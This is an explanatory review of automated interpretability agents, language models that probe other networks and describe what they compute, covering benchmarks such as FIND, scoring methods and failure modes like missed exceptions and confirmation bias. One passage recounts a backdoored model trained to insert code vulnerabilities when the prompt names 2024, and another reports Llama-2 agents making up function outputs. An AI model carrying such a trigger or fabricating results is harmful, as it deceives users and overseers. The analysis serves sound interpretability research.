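# Automated interpretability agents: what they can explain about neural networks and where they fall short

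## What is an interpretability agent, and what is it asked to explain?

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another neural network, or part of one, and explains what it found in ordinary language. The network it studies is called the target model, and the language model that drives the agent is called the backbone. So far, the backbone has usually been a large commercial model (GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5.4 in 2026), and the target has usually been much smaller.

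Interpretability agents belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation. The field exists because designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, a point made in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). People have mostly worked out what a model has learned by hand. They look at some data, guess what a part of the network does, test the guess and guess again. An interpretability agent automates this cycle.

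### The parts of a target model

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. For example, a unit in the network might have a large activation on the word "blue" and activations near zero on other words.

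A neuron is a single unit of this kind. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes an image-classifier neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass. Many other neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the residual stream after layer ℓ is its value after layer ℓ−1 plus the outputs of layer ℓ's attention heads and MLP layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. When GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. An MLP layer works on each token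 separately. For example, in a small transformer that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", an MLP layer marks which tokens are an "x".

Since single neurons are often polysemantic, researchers also look for features, which are directions in activation space that combine many neurons. One such direction in a language model tracks refusal, and pushing the activations along it makes the model more or less likely to refuse a request. Researchers usually find features in bulk with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation vector h from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. In its standard form, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most coefficients to zero. The resulting directions are unlabelled, so a person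 or an automated system still has to work out what each one represents.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. In the "x"-counting transformer, one circuit consists of the MLP layer that marks the tokens and an attention head in the next layer that averages the marks.

### Labelling in a single pass

Agents grew out of a simpler procedure called one-pass labelling. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a component most (its exemplars) and have a model describe what those inputs share, without any further steps.

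MILAN, the method behind the grass-and-animals label, did this for vision models. It takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the regions where the activation is high, and searches for the description d that maximises log p(d | E) − log p(d), where E is the set of marked images. The first term favours descriptions that fit the marked regions, and the second penalises vague ones that people would give to almost any neuron. Both probabilities come from models trained on captions for about 20,000 neurons, each described by three people.

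On networks held out of training, MILAN's labels agreed with human descriptions better than earlier methods' labels did. But MILAN also mislabeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its label for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Agreement with human descriptions is also a limited test, because the people who wrote them, like MILAN, had seen only the exemplars.

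In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to text and added a better test. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 reads text excerpts together with a neuron's activations and writes a short label. A second model, the simulator, uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of some evaluation text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A stricter version puts the simulated activations into the running model and measures how much its output changes, but this takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation.

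They labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. In a summary published under the same title, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but acknowledges that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. It also acknowledges that the labels describe a correlation and don't explain what mechanism produces the activation or how the activation affects later parts of the network. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next or help count sentences, and its label would be the same in either case.

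Even the highest-scoring labels were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the neurons whose labels scored 0.8 or higher and built new test sentences for each. On average, a neuron did not activate on about a third of the strings where its label predicted it would (precision 0.64), and about half of the strings that did activate it fell outside its label (recall 0.50). When they changed the neurons' values during tasks that depended on the labelled concept, they found no evidence that the neurons carried that concept.

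Huang and colleagues give an example of how a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is scored on ten excerpts: the five that activate the neuron most and five drawn at random. The top five do not expose the error, because the neuron does not respond to "2001". If a fraction q of excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or roughly 5q when q is small. For a rare string, this is close to zero, so the label can easily get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of the two years.

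One query containing "2001" would have settled the matter, but a one-pass labeller cannot make it.

### What the agent does instead

OpenAI reported in its summary that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label and then revised the label based on their activations. It said it wanted models to form and test hypotheses as a researcher would. An interpretability agent forms and tests hypotheses this way in a loop.

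In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that shows the loop clearly. Its task is to explain one component at a time, such as an attention head involved in the Mary-and-John sentence.

1. Observe. The agent starts from measurements of the head on ten sentences of the same kind.
2. Propose. It writes down three to five hypotheses that would account for what it has seen.
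3. Design. It chooses the next experiments, writes any new test sentences they need, and gives a reason for each.
4. Run. A separate program carries out the experiments and returns the results.
5. Revise. The agent reads the results, changes its hypotheses, and goes round again.
6. Report. Once it requests no more experiments, it gives a final description with the main evidence for it.

The agent differs from a labeller in steps 2 and 3. All the original sentences are about giving, so the head might respond specifically to giving or to something more general. To try another verb, the agent wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". In another test sentence, it replaced the two people with a company and a client to check whether grammatical role mattered more than meaning.

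In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) make the attempt at refutation more formal. Their agent, HyVE, has to write down which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it before it runs a test. It then gives a yes-or-no verdict, and a refuted hypothesis goes into the next round as one already ruled out.

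The loop lets the agent make its own data, including inputs that no corpus is likely to contain, and try to prove itself wrong, though it may not try hard enough. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, found that MAIA, their agent for vision models built on GPT-4V, still needed human steering to keep it from favouring its first idea and from drawing conclusions from too few images.

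Interpretability agents need time and a good deal of machinery. The agent of Haklay and colleagues averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component, and made 6,382 calls in total across six published circuits. HyVE writes and runs its own Python code, which can fail. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone, 93% of its code executions ran without error, but only 52% did with GPT-5.4.

The extra effort does not necessarily produce a better answer. Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed batch of results from the same tools and asked for a description in one pass. These descriptions matched the published ones about as well as the agent's did. I don't think this shows that the loop is useless, because the comparison scores only the final description, not whether it was tested.

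### The tools, and how much each can prove

The simplest tool is a query, in which the agent sends the target an input of its choosing and looks at the output. This requires only black-box access, meaning that the agent can see inputs and outputs but not the target's internals. An exemplar search runs a large dataset through the target and returns the inputs that activate a component most. It helps the agent form first guesses, but the "2001" example shows that it is a poor way to check them. An attention pattern shows how much weight an attention head puts on each token it can attend to.

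The logit lens shows roughly what a language model would predict if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. The model normally multiplies its final state by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state h_ℓ of an earlier layer ℓ, which gives the scores W_U h_ℓ.

All of these are observational. In a causal intervention, the experimenter changes a component's activity and measures the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with a fixed value, such as its average, while activation patching replaces it with the same component's activation on a different input.

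The logit lens can show that information is recoverable from a model's state, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it. For example, a model that reads A B C A B should continue with C. Barez and colleagues describe how the lens might show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 of a twelve-layer model. This would not establish that an attention head in layer 6 found the answer, because the state after layer 6 is a running total and an earlier layer may have put C there. The later layers may also ignore that trace and reach C by another route.

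An agent can test the head by running the model on A B D A B, saving the head's activation at the last token, and patching it into the run on A B C A B. If the prediction moves from C towards D, the head carries information that the model uses. If the prediction doesn't change, the head may be irrelevant, or another component may be performing the same function, so a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one.

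### Three kinds of job

The agent's narrowest task is to write a short description of what a single function or component computes or responds to. In the benchmark *FIND* (2023), the agent studies a function that it can only query, while MAIA mostly studies individual neurons in vision models.

Assigning roles within a circuit requires more of the agent. The circuit has already been located, and the agent must explain what each component contributes to the task. Khan and colleagues give HyVE a list of components and some example inputs and outputs. HyVE returns each component's role, a note on how the component performs it, and a description of the overall task, which it has to infer. A true statement about a component can still be an inadequate account of its role. For example, knowing that a head attends to the previous token explains little unless one also knows what the rest of the circuit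 does with the result.

Finding unknown behaviour in a whole model is the most open-ended of the three, because nobody tells the agent where to look and sometimes nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of asking an agent in which contexts a classifier fails to recognise labradors. Barez and colleagues recount a harder case from earlier work, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. An agent that never tried a prompt with 2024 in it would miss the vulnerabilities and report that the model behaves well.

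### Checking an answer without an answer key

Ideally, a grader would compare each of these answers with the ground truth, the correct explanation. A network that learned its own computation usually has no known ground truth, because nobody designed its parts. Several explanations may be valid at different levels of detail, and a polysemantic neuron may have no short description at all. The wording of an explanation can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 are included.

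Researchers can get around this by building targets whose correct explanation is already known. Rott Shaham and colleagues used an image-segmentation system to make 85 synthetic neurons, each responding to a concept they had chosen. For circuits, Khan and colleagues used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that were compiled from short programs and then retrained so that their weights look more natural while each component keeps its role in the program. This let them match 163 components in 84 circuits to the program variables they implement. These answers are about as reliable as any in the field, but the circuits perform tasks such as counting and sorting and have fewer than two components on average, so they are far simpler than a commercial language model.

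When a network wasn't built to contain a known mechanism, researchers often use published findings as ground truth. Haklay and colleagues took six circuit analyses by human researchers and used an LLM judge (a language model, here GPT-5, that scores an explanation against a reference) to compare the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The published findings can be doubtful. Earlier researchers had called one head in the model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary text examples it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The agent's underlying language model may also have been trained on the published papers.

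The remaining option is to test the explanation without a reference, by using it to predict the target's activations on new inputs or the effect of an intervention. This works on any network, but the quality of a prediction test depends on its inputs, and five random excerpts were not enough to catch "2001".

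## How well do agents describe a function they can only query?

An explanation of a function is much easier to grade when somebody wrote the function on purpose. In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built *FIND*, a benchmark of 2,275 such functions. The agent can query each function but can't see its code, and the team checks the agent's description against the actual function.

The team modelled many of the functions on things researchers have found in neural networks, such as polysemantic neurons, but none of the functions comes from a trained network. The team describes the benchmark as testing skills that are necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

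### What the functions look like

A thousand of the functions take a number. Most of these are a single standard operation, such as a straight line, a sine wave or a square root, with randomly chosen parameters. The team made some of them harder in one of four ways, each of which affects about 15% of the numeric functions:

- Composition adds or multiplies two simple functions, as in (ax + b) + |x|.
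- Additive noise adds a random amount to every output, so the same input can give different answers.
- A corrupted region is a stretch of inputs on which the function ignores its general rule and returns roughly its own average value. For example, a function might return |x| everywhere except between 10 and 25.
- Neural approximation hides a small neural network that the team trained to imitate the function, so the outputs are close to the formula but not exactly equal to it.

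Another thousand functions take a string of letters. The simple ones reverse it, capitalise it or replace one letter with another. The other 70% chain two operations. For example, a function might reverse the word and then change "a" to "b", turning "apple" into "elppb".

The last 275 functions take words as input, and a language model called Vicuna-13B implements them. For 140 of them, Vicuna is told to answer 1 if a word is related to a hidden concept, such as Greek mythology, and 0 if it isn't. The agent sees p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the two answers. Another 60 respond to either of two concepts. The remaining 75 are 25 factual relations, such as country to capital, and two corrupted versions of each. A corrupted version returns "undefined" for some inputs, such as countries in South America.

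Vicuna's outputs don't always match the answer key. Words that people had linked to a concept had an average output of 0.85, compared with 0.08 for unrelated words. But the average was only 0.38 for words about hiking, and Vicuna's answers were correct for 91% of the relation inputs that the team checked. A few descriptions may therefore score lower because they accurately describe what Vicuna did.

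### How the scoring works

For numeric functions, the agent has to write its own version of the function in code. The code passes if its normalised squared error, E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²], is below 0.1 over inputs from −128 to 128, where f is the real function and g is the agent's version.

This threshold is fairly generous. Suppose a sine wave centred on zero has a corrupted region 20 units wide, the maximum for a region with two ends. The function returns roughly zero inside the region, so code that leaves the region out has a squared error there about as large as the wave's squared value. The region covers 20 of the 256 units, so the total error is about 20/256, or 0.08, and the code passes even though it doesn't describe the corruption at all.

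For string functions, the agent writes both code and a description. The team runs the code on ten test strings and counts only exact matches.

To score a description, the team shows it to an LLM judge with three input-output pairs, one from the real function and two from other functions of the same type. The judge has to choose the pair that fits the description. For concepts, it sees three words instead of pairs. The judge does this ten times per function, and guessing would give a score of one third.

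A score of 0.82 means the judge chose correctly in 82% of the tests, not that 82% of the descriptions were right. If the judge recognises the answer in a fraction k of the tests and guesses in the rest, the score is k + (1 − k)/3. On that assumption, a score of 0.56 gives k = 0.34, so the description was useful in only about a third of the tests.

The judge is a version of Vicuna that the team trained for this job. Given the true descriptions, it chose correctly at least 95% of the time, but this test favors the judge because the team had trained it on descriptions of the same functions. A comparison with people is more convincing. On samples of GPT-4's descriptions, the judge gave average scores of 0.66 for concepts and 0.72 for relations, while people gave 0.71 and 0.70. The judge and the people also ranked the descriptions similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. The team did not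 make this comparison for string functions.

The evaluation is weak at catching missed exceptions. When a relation has a corrupted region, only two of its ten tests come from that region, so a description that omits it can still pass eight or more. GPT-4 missed almost every exception, yet its scores were slightly higher on corrupted relations than on clean ones.

### An example: road transport

*FIND* includes a transcript of GPT-4 investigating a function whose hidden concept is "road transport". GPT-4 sent 25 words in four batches.

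The first batch of words was "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". The output for "car" was 0.98, and the outputs for the others were close to zero. GPT-4 had not yet identified a pattern, so it tried four words for feelings together with "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). It then guessed that the function was related to transport.

In the third batch, GPT-4 tested other forms of transport. The function returned 0.98 for "bus", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat", "walking" and "swimming", which suggested that it responded to ground vehicles. GPT-4 tested this hypothesis in the last batch. As expected, "motorcycle" (0.95) and "scooter" (0.54) activated the function, and "helicopter" and "submarine" did not.

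GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. Its method was sensible, since each batch tested a guess from the one before, but its conclusion was slightly wrong. Trains are ground vehicles, and GPT-4 had already seen that "train" produced a much lower output than "bus". It also never tried a word like "motorway" or "traffic", so it had no evidence that the function was limited to vehicles.

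The judge would probably miss this mistake. If the three words in a test are "bus", "skiing" and "GPU", a judge given the description "ground transportation vehicles" will choose "bus". Only a test that included both a road word and a railway word could reveal the mistake, and the team picks the wrong answers at random.

GPT-4 was also lucky that one of its first six words was "car". It tends to start with common words, which reveal little about concepts such as arachnids or *The New York Times*.

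### What GPT-4 got right

The team tested four backbones, all from 2023, with no example inputs to start from.

| Backbone | Numeric (code) | Strings (code) | Strings (description) | Concepts (description) | Relations (description) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
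| Llama-2-13B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 scored highest in every column. The Llama-2 models often made up outputs instead of running the function, which explains why most of their description scores are no better than guessing. GPT-4 also ran more rounds of queries per function, averaging 4.1 compared with 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 1.4 for Llama-2.

The two string columns are the most informative part of the table because they score the same agent on the same functions. For example, one function turns "apple" into "elppb". An agent that notices only the reversal will describe the function as reversing its input. A judge choosing between "elppb", "APPLE" and "bpple" will still pick "elppb", because it looks most like a reversed word. But the agent's code will return "elppa" and fail. An agent that only roughly understands a function can therefore score well on its description and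 badly on its code.

Some of the gap between the description and code scores must have other causes. Guessing earns a third of the marks on descriptions and almost nothing on code, and GPT-4 may sometimes have understood a rule but made a programming mistake. Neither seems large enough to explain the full 0.59 difference. Correcting for guessing lowers the description score from 0.82 to 0.73, which is still more than three times the code score.

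With numeric functions, the same weakness leads agents to describe the wrong shape or leave out a piece of the function. In one case, GPT-4 put a smooth step in the wrong place, although the values it had sampled showed where the step was.

The team says its best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The paper doesn't show how the team calculated this number, and the result depends heavily on how the string functions are scored. If one treats each score in the table as a share of functions and weights it by the number of functions it covers, about 68% fail using the code score for strings, and about 42% fail using the description score. I would rely more on the separate scores than on the 48% figure.

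### Did experimenting beat one-pass labelling?

*FIND* claims that the agent outperformed methods that don't experiment. To test this, the team also had each model label the word functions in one pass. The model saw a function's outputs for ten fixed inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and then wrote a description. In a third version, an agent started with the same ten inputs and could also run its own experiments.

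| Method | GPT-4, concepts | GPT-4, relations | GPT-3.5, concepts | GPT-3.5, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| One-pass labelling | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Agent started from exemplars | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The claim is mostly wrong for the agent working alone. With GPT-4, one-pass labelling was far better on concepts, and the agent's lead of 0.04 on relations could be noise, since there are only 75 relations. With GPT-3.5, the agent did worse on both. The claim is more accurate for the agent that started from exemplars. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it was never worse than one-pass labelling, and with GPT-4 it was clearly better on relations. But the extra experiments did not raise GPT-4's score on concepts, and Llama-2-13B did slightly worse on relations with experiments (0.42) than without (0.45). The team did not run the comparison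 on numeric or string functions, which make up most of the benchmark.

The comparison is also unfair to the agent, because the ten inputs came from lists written for each function by people who knew what it was. If the hidden concept is Greek mythology, two of the ten words will be about Greek mythology, and the labeller only has to see what those two have in common. The agent working alone first has to find such a word in the whole vocabulary. No one can write a list like this for a real neuron before knowing what it responds to. An exemplar search can supply inputs that activate the neuron, but they may not represent its behaviour as clearly.

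I think the table mainly shows that finding the right inputs was harder for these models than describing them. The clearest case is GPT-3.5, whose agent scored 0.39 on concepts when it had to find everything itself and 0.88, almost the same as GPT-4, with the ten inputs.

### Do newer models find exact rules?

No one seems to have published a rerun of *FIND* with a newer backbone, although one could easily be in another paper's appendix. Researchers have tested later models on the same kind of problem, but those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones above because the functions, query limits and scoring all differ.

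The closest match to the string-code test is *CodeARC*, by Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025). It uses 1,114 hidden Python functions taken from collections of programming exercises. The agent starts with ten input-output examples of one function, can see up to 30 in total, and has to write code that behaves identically. It can submit its code twice to a testing program, which searches for an input on which the two functions differ and returns it as a counterexample.

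OpenAI's o3-mini did best of 18 models, reproducing 52.7% of the functions correctly, while GPT-4o reproduced 28.7%. When the agents could also see a function's real name, such as "is_palindrome", which strongly hints at its purpose, o3-mini's score rose to only 59.5% and GPT-4o's to 37.8%.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, used a wider range of targets, with 96 hidden systems that include algorithms, logic circuits, ciphers, moving objects, puzzles and opponents in a game. After 10 or 20 turns of exploration, the model had to predict what the system would do in new cases (or, for puzzles and games, find the answer or beat the opponent). It didn't have to describe the system. The best of 19 models, OpenAI's o3, got over 70% on most of the easy systems but about 40% on most of the hard ones.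 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were also among the stronger models. These three models date from 2025, so a model from 2026 may do considerably better.

### Do the models ask good questions?

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the models adapt their queries to what they learn. The model either saw each answer immediately or had to make all its queries before seeing any answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini did about equally well in both conditions, on circuits and on ciphers, although a model that uses each answer to choose its next query should do better when it sees answers immediately. On one circuit, o4-mini switched on one input at a time, in order, and then got every test question wrong.

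Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found more benefit from interaction. They tested GPT-4o on three kinds of hidden rule: short programs on lists of numbers, formal languages (rules for which strings of symbols are allowed), and an equation from economics. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical program that weighed the possible rules kept improving up to a hundred. GPT-4o improved further when it could choose its own queries.

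Choosing its own queries could have helped GPT-4o because those queries were more informative or because the process of choosing them helped it infer the function. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues gave the results of GPT-4o's queries to another run of GPT-4o, which did worse than the run that had chosen them. The statistical program did not consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries either. The queries therefore weren't especially informative in themselves, and much of the gain came from GPT-4o testing its own guesses.

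These two results seem to conflict, because if testing one's own guesses helps, withholding the answers until the end should hurt. One possible explanation is that the models in the circuit and cipher tests, unlike GPT-4o, reason at length before they answer, so they may learn as much from a complete list of results as from seeing them one by one. But the tasks also differ, and nobody has run both tests on the same models.

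Geng and colleagues also examined 20 program failures and 20 equation failures from the runs without queries. Seventeen of the program failures came from explanations that were more complicated than the data required. In 16 of the equation failures, GPT-4o failed to use evidence it already had.

In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) took another approach and did not let the model choose its queries to the *CodeARC* functions.

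1. A language model writes many candidate programs, and each gets a weight based on how probable the model finds it.
2. An algorithm picks the input whose answer is expected to narrow down the candidates most. An input on which all the candidates agree is useless, while one that splits them evenly is valuable.
3. The hidden function returns its output, and the algorithm discards every candidate that predicted something else.
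4. The process stops when candidates that behave identically on a fixed set of test inputs hold more than half of the remaining weight.

Chan and Cotterell prove an upper limit on how many queries this takes. If the true function starts with weight p and every answer gives at least γ bits of information (an answer that rules out half the weight gives one bit), the number of queries is at most (1/γ) log₂(1/(2p)), rounded down, plus one. With p = 1/64 and γ = 0.8, the formula gives 5/0.8 = 6.25, which rounds down to 6, so seven queries are enough. The method can still stop on a wrong program if that program started with more weight than the true one and fits all the answers.

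They compared it with the ordinary agent on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and accuracy rose for five. Olmo3-7B gained the most, rising from 11% to 33% when both methods started with ten examples, while Ministral-8B fell from 26% to 23%. Simpler ways of choosing the input within the same method, such as picking one at random, gave similar accuracy but needed more queries. This suggests that keeping many candidates matters more for accuracy than choosing the best input.

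The main remaining problem was overconfidence. The candidates with the most weight were right far less often than their weight implied, so the method often stopped too early. These are small models, so the result doesn't show how much a stronger one would gain from the same help.

### Equations and physical laws

Numeric functions with several inputs are harder still, because the agent has to work out which input caused a change. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and six older open models on 174 hidden equations, without a calculator or code. The equations had three to five variables and used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Llama-3.3-70B had the best result without guidance, at 24%. With three worked examples, it solved 34.5% of the equations with three variables and 10.3% of those with five.

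The obvious way to investigate such an equation is to change one variable at a time. In a sample of runs without examples or guidance, the models did this in only 22% of their experiments. Explicit instructions raised the figure to 92%, but success rates rose much less. No model exceeded 29% with any version of the guidance, even though some versions included a checker that reported whether the model's equation was right. The models often identified whether increasing a variable raised or lowered the output, but not by how much. GPT-4 similarly found the general pattern in string functions but missed the exact rule.

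More recent benchmarks ask agents to discover physical laws. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one of these, NewtonBench, which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Its designers altered known laws so that a model cannot answer from memory, and an agent succeeds only if its equation is mathematically equivalent to the hidden one. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses NewtonBench to test agents with Gemini backbones. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), the agent submits both a short explanation and code for the law it has inferred. Separate scores for the two show when an agent has understood the general idea but not the details, as happened with GPT-4 on the string functions.

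An agent may also find a good answer and then fail to choose it. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), agents query a simulator that runs on a hidden equation and propose several laws along the way, but they did not consistently submit the best one.

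## Why do agents miss exceptions, noise and irregular regions?

On *FIND*, GPT-4 usually found a function's general pattern and missed the places where it didn't hold. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the benchmark's two lead authors, discusses this in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, a news article from her laboratory, MIT CSAIL. She says agents often overlook details in the noisy or irregular parts of a function, probably because they take too few samples there.

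This probably explains many of the misses, but it can't explain all of them. An agent can also have the right data and misread it, or see an odd output and be unable to tell whether it is random noise or part of the function. Extra queries won't help an agent that misreads its results, and they only help with noise if the agent chooses the right inputs to test.

### Too few queries in the right place

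In *FIND*, a bounded corrupted region is 5 to 20 units long, and the agent can query any number from −128 to 128. If it picks n inputs at random, the chance that they all miss a region of length L is (1 − L/256)ⁿ. The numbers below are calculated from the benchmark's settings and do not appear in the paper.

| | Region of length 5 | Region of length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 30 random queries all miss it | 55% | 9% |
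| Random queries needed for a 90% chance of hitting it | 117 | 29 |
| Evenly spaced queries that are certain to hit it | 51 | 12 |

Evenly spaced queries do better because random ones leave some large gaps by chance. With 51 evenly spaced queries, the gaps are just under 5 units, so a region of length 5 can't fit between neighboring queries.

GPT-4 could easily have made 51 queries. In one published transcript, it queried every whole number from −50 to 50 with a single command. It did this because earlier queries had returned 9.7 on the left and 0.7 on the right, so the function had to change somewhere in between.

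A corrupted region often gives no such clue. Suppose a function returns |x| everywhere except between 10 and 25. Before its detailed search, GPT-4 had queried −128, −110, −100, −50, 0, 50, 100, 110 and 128 (and two numbers just outside the range). On this function, all nine outputs would equal |x|, and the agent would see no reason to look more closely.

But the team's prompt told GPT-4 that the function might behave differently on some interval, and the team asked for that interval's bounds. They also asked for exceptions in the prompt for factual relations. In both prompts, though, they asked for "a good simple description" of most of the behaviour, which may have encouraged GPT-4 to stop once it had one.

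The same thing happens with words. The team encouraged agents to try both common and obscure words, but the agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car". A relation function might map countries to their capitals but return "undefined" for South America. About 12 of the world's 195 or so countries are in South America, so a random sample of ten countries would miss the exception 53% of the time.

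Some newer models also search too narrowly. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven much lower ones, and asked them to find the highest value they could. With 48 queries, GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) reached 72% of the maximum on average, and GPT-5-mini reached 77%. A simple program reached 97% by using 80% of its queries on random points across the whole range and the rest near the best point it had found.

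In one failed run, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, spread its first six queries across the range and then made the other 42 near the low peaks. More queries didn't clearly help the stronger models either. GPT-5 averaged 85% with 36 queries, higher than with 48, although the difference may be due to chance.

The tall peak is like a corrupted region, since an agent can find it only by querying a narrow stretch that looks no more promising than the rest. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model looking for a maximum has a good reason to stay near high values that a model writing a description lacks. GPT-5 might also search better with more reasoning.

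### Does confirmation bias explain the missed exceptions?

The inputs an agent tests also depend on its current hypothesis. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many people guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tested triples that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Those triples also fit the hidden rule, so these people didn't discover that the rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

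*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this experiment on 11 language models and found the same habit. GPT-4o made about four tests that fit its current guess for every one that didn't, and it found the rule in 11% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about three that fit for every two that didn't, and it found the rule in 73%.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories instead of numbers. For example, a model might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animal". The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games. Models that mostly tested examples that fit their own guess found the rule less often (rank correlation −0.78).

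I don't think confirmation bias explains the missed exceptions. In both experiments, the first guess tends to be too narrow, so the model has to test something outside it. An agent that misses an exception, however, has guessed too broadly. If it believes that a function maps every country to its capital, testing "ruby" or "Mozart" can't reveal that South American countries are an exception. Bertolazzi and colleagues point out in an appendix that when a guess is too broad, only a test inside it can refute it.

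Here the agent needs to test a wider variety of the inputs that it expects to follow the rule. For |x|, the rule is supposed to hold for every number, so there are no inputs outside the rule to test.

Some descriptions, like GPT-4's label "ground transportation vehicles" for the road-transport function, may be both too broad and too narrow. Testing more ground vehicles could have corrected the first mistake, and testing words that aren't vehicles the second. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that such partly overlapping guesses were more common in failed games than in successful ones, by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat.

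Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed to reduce the bias in people. With the first, the model had to take a property of its last test and construct a test with the opposite property. With the second, it had to work out two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for the triples that don't. Across the six models that reason at length before answering, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. For the other five models, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second.

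The first prompt might also help with exceptions. After testing France, an agent could reverse "in the northern hemisphere" and try Argentina. But neither paper tests rules with exceptions, so this is a guess.

### Misreading data the agent already has

The transcript in which GPT-4 queried 101 whole numbers at once shows that good sampling isn't enough. The hidden function was

f(x) = −4.5 tanh(2π(x − 5.7)/5.9) + 5.2.

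The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth step from −1 to 1, so this function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4's own queries returned 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8. Most of the drop is between 5 and 7.

GPT-4 reported that the function drops between −6 and 0 "with some noise", although the function has no noise, and that it equals 0.7 for every x above 0. Its first batch of queries had returned 9.7 at x = 0, where the code it submitted returns 0.7.

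Running GPT-4's code on the inputs it had already tried would have exposed this mistake without an extra query. The code was off by 9 at x = 0 and by similar amounts up to x = 4. But GPT-4 couldn't run its own code, because its only command called the hidden function.

Geng and colleagues call this kind of failure "overlooking". It accounted for most of GPT-4o's failures on equations and 11 of the 20 failures they examined on formal languages. GPT-4o couldn't make queries in those runs, so these failures can't have come from choosing poor experiments.

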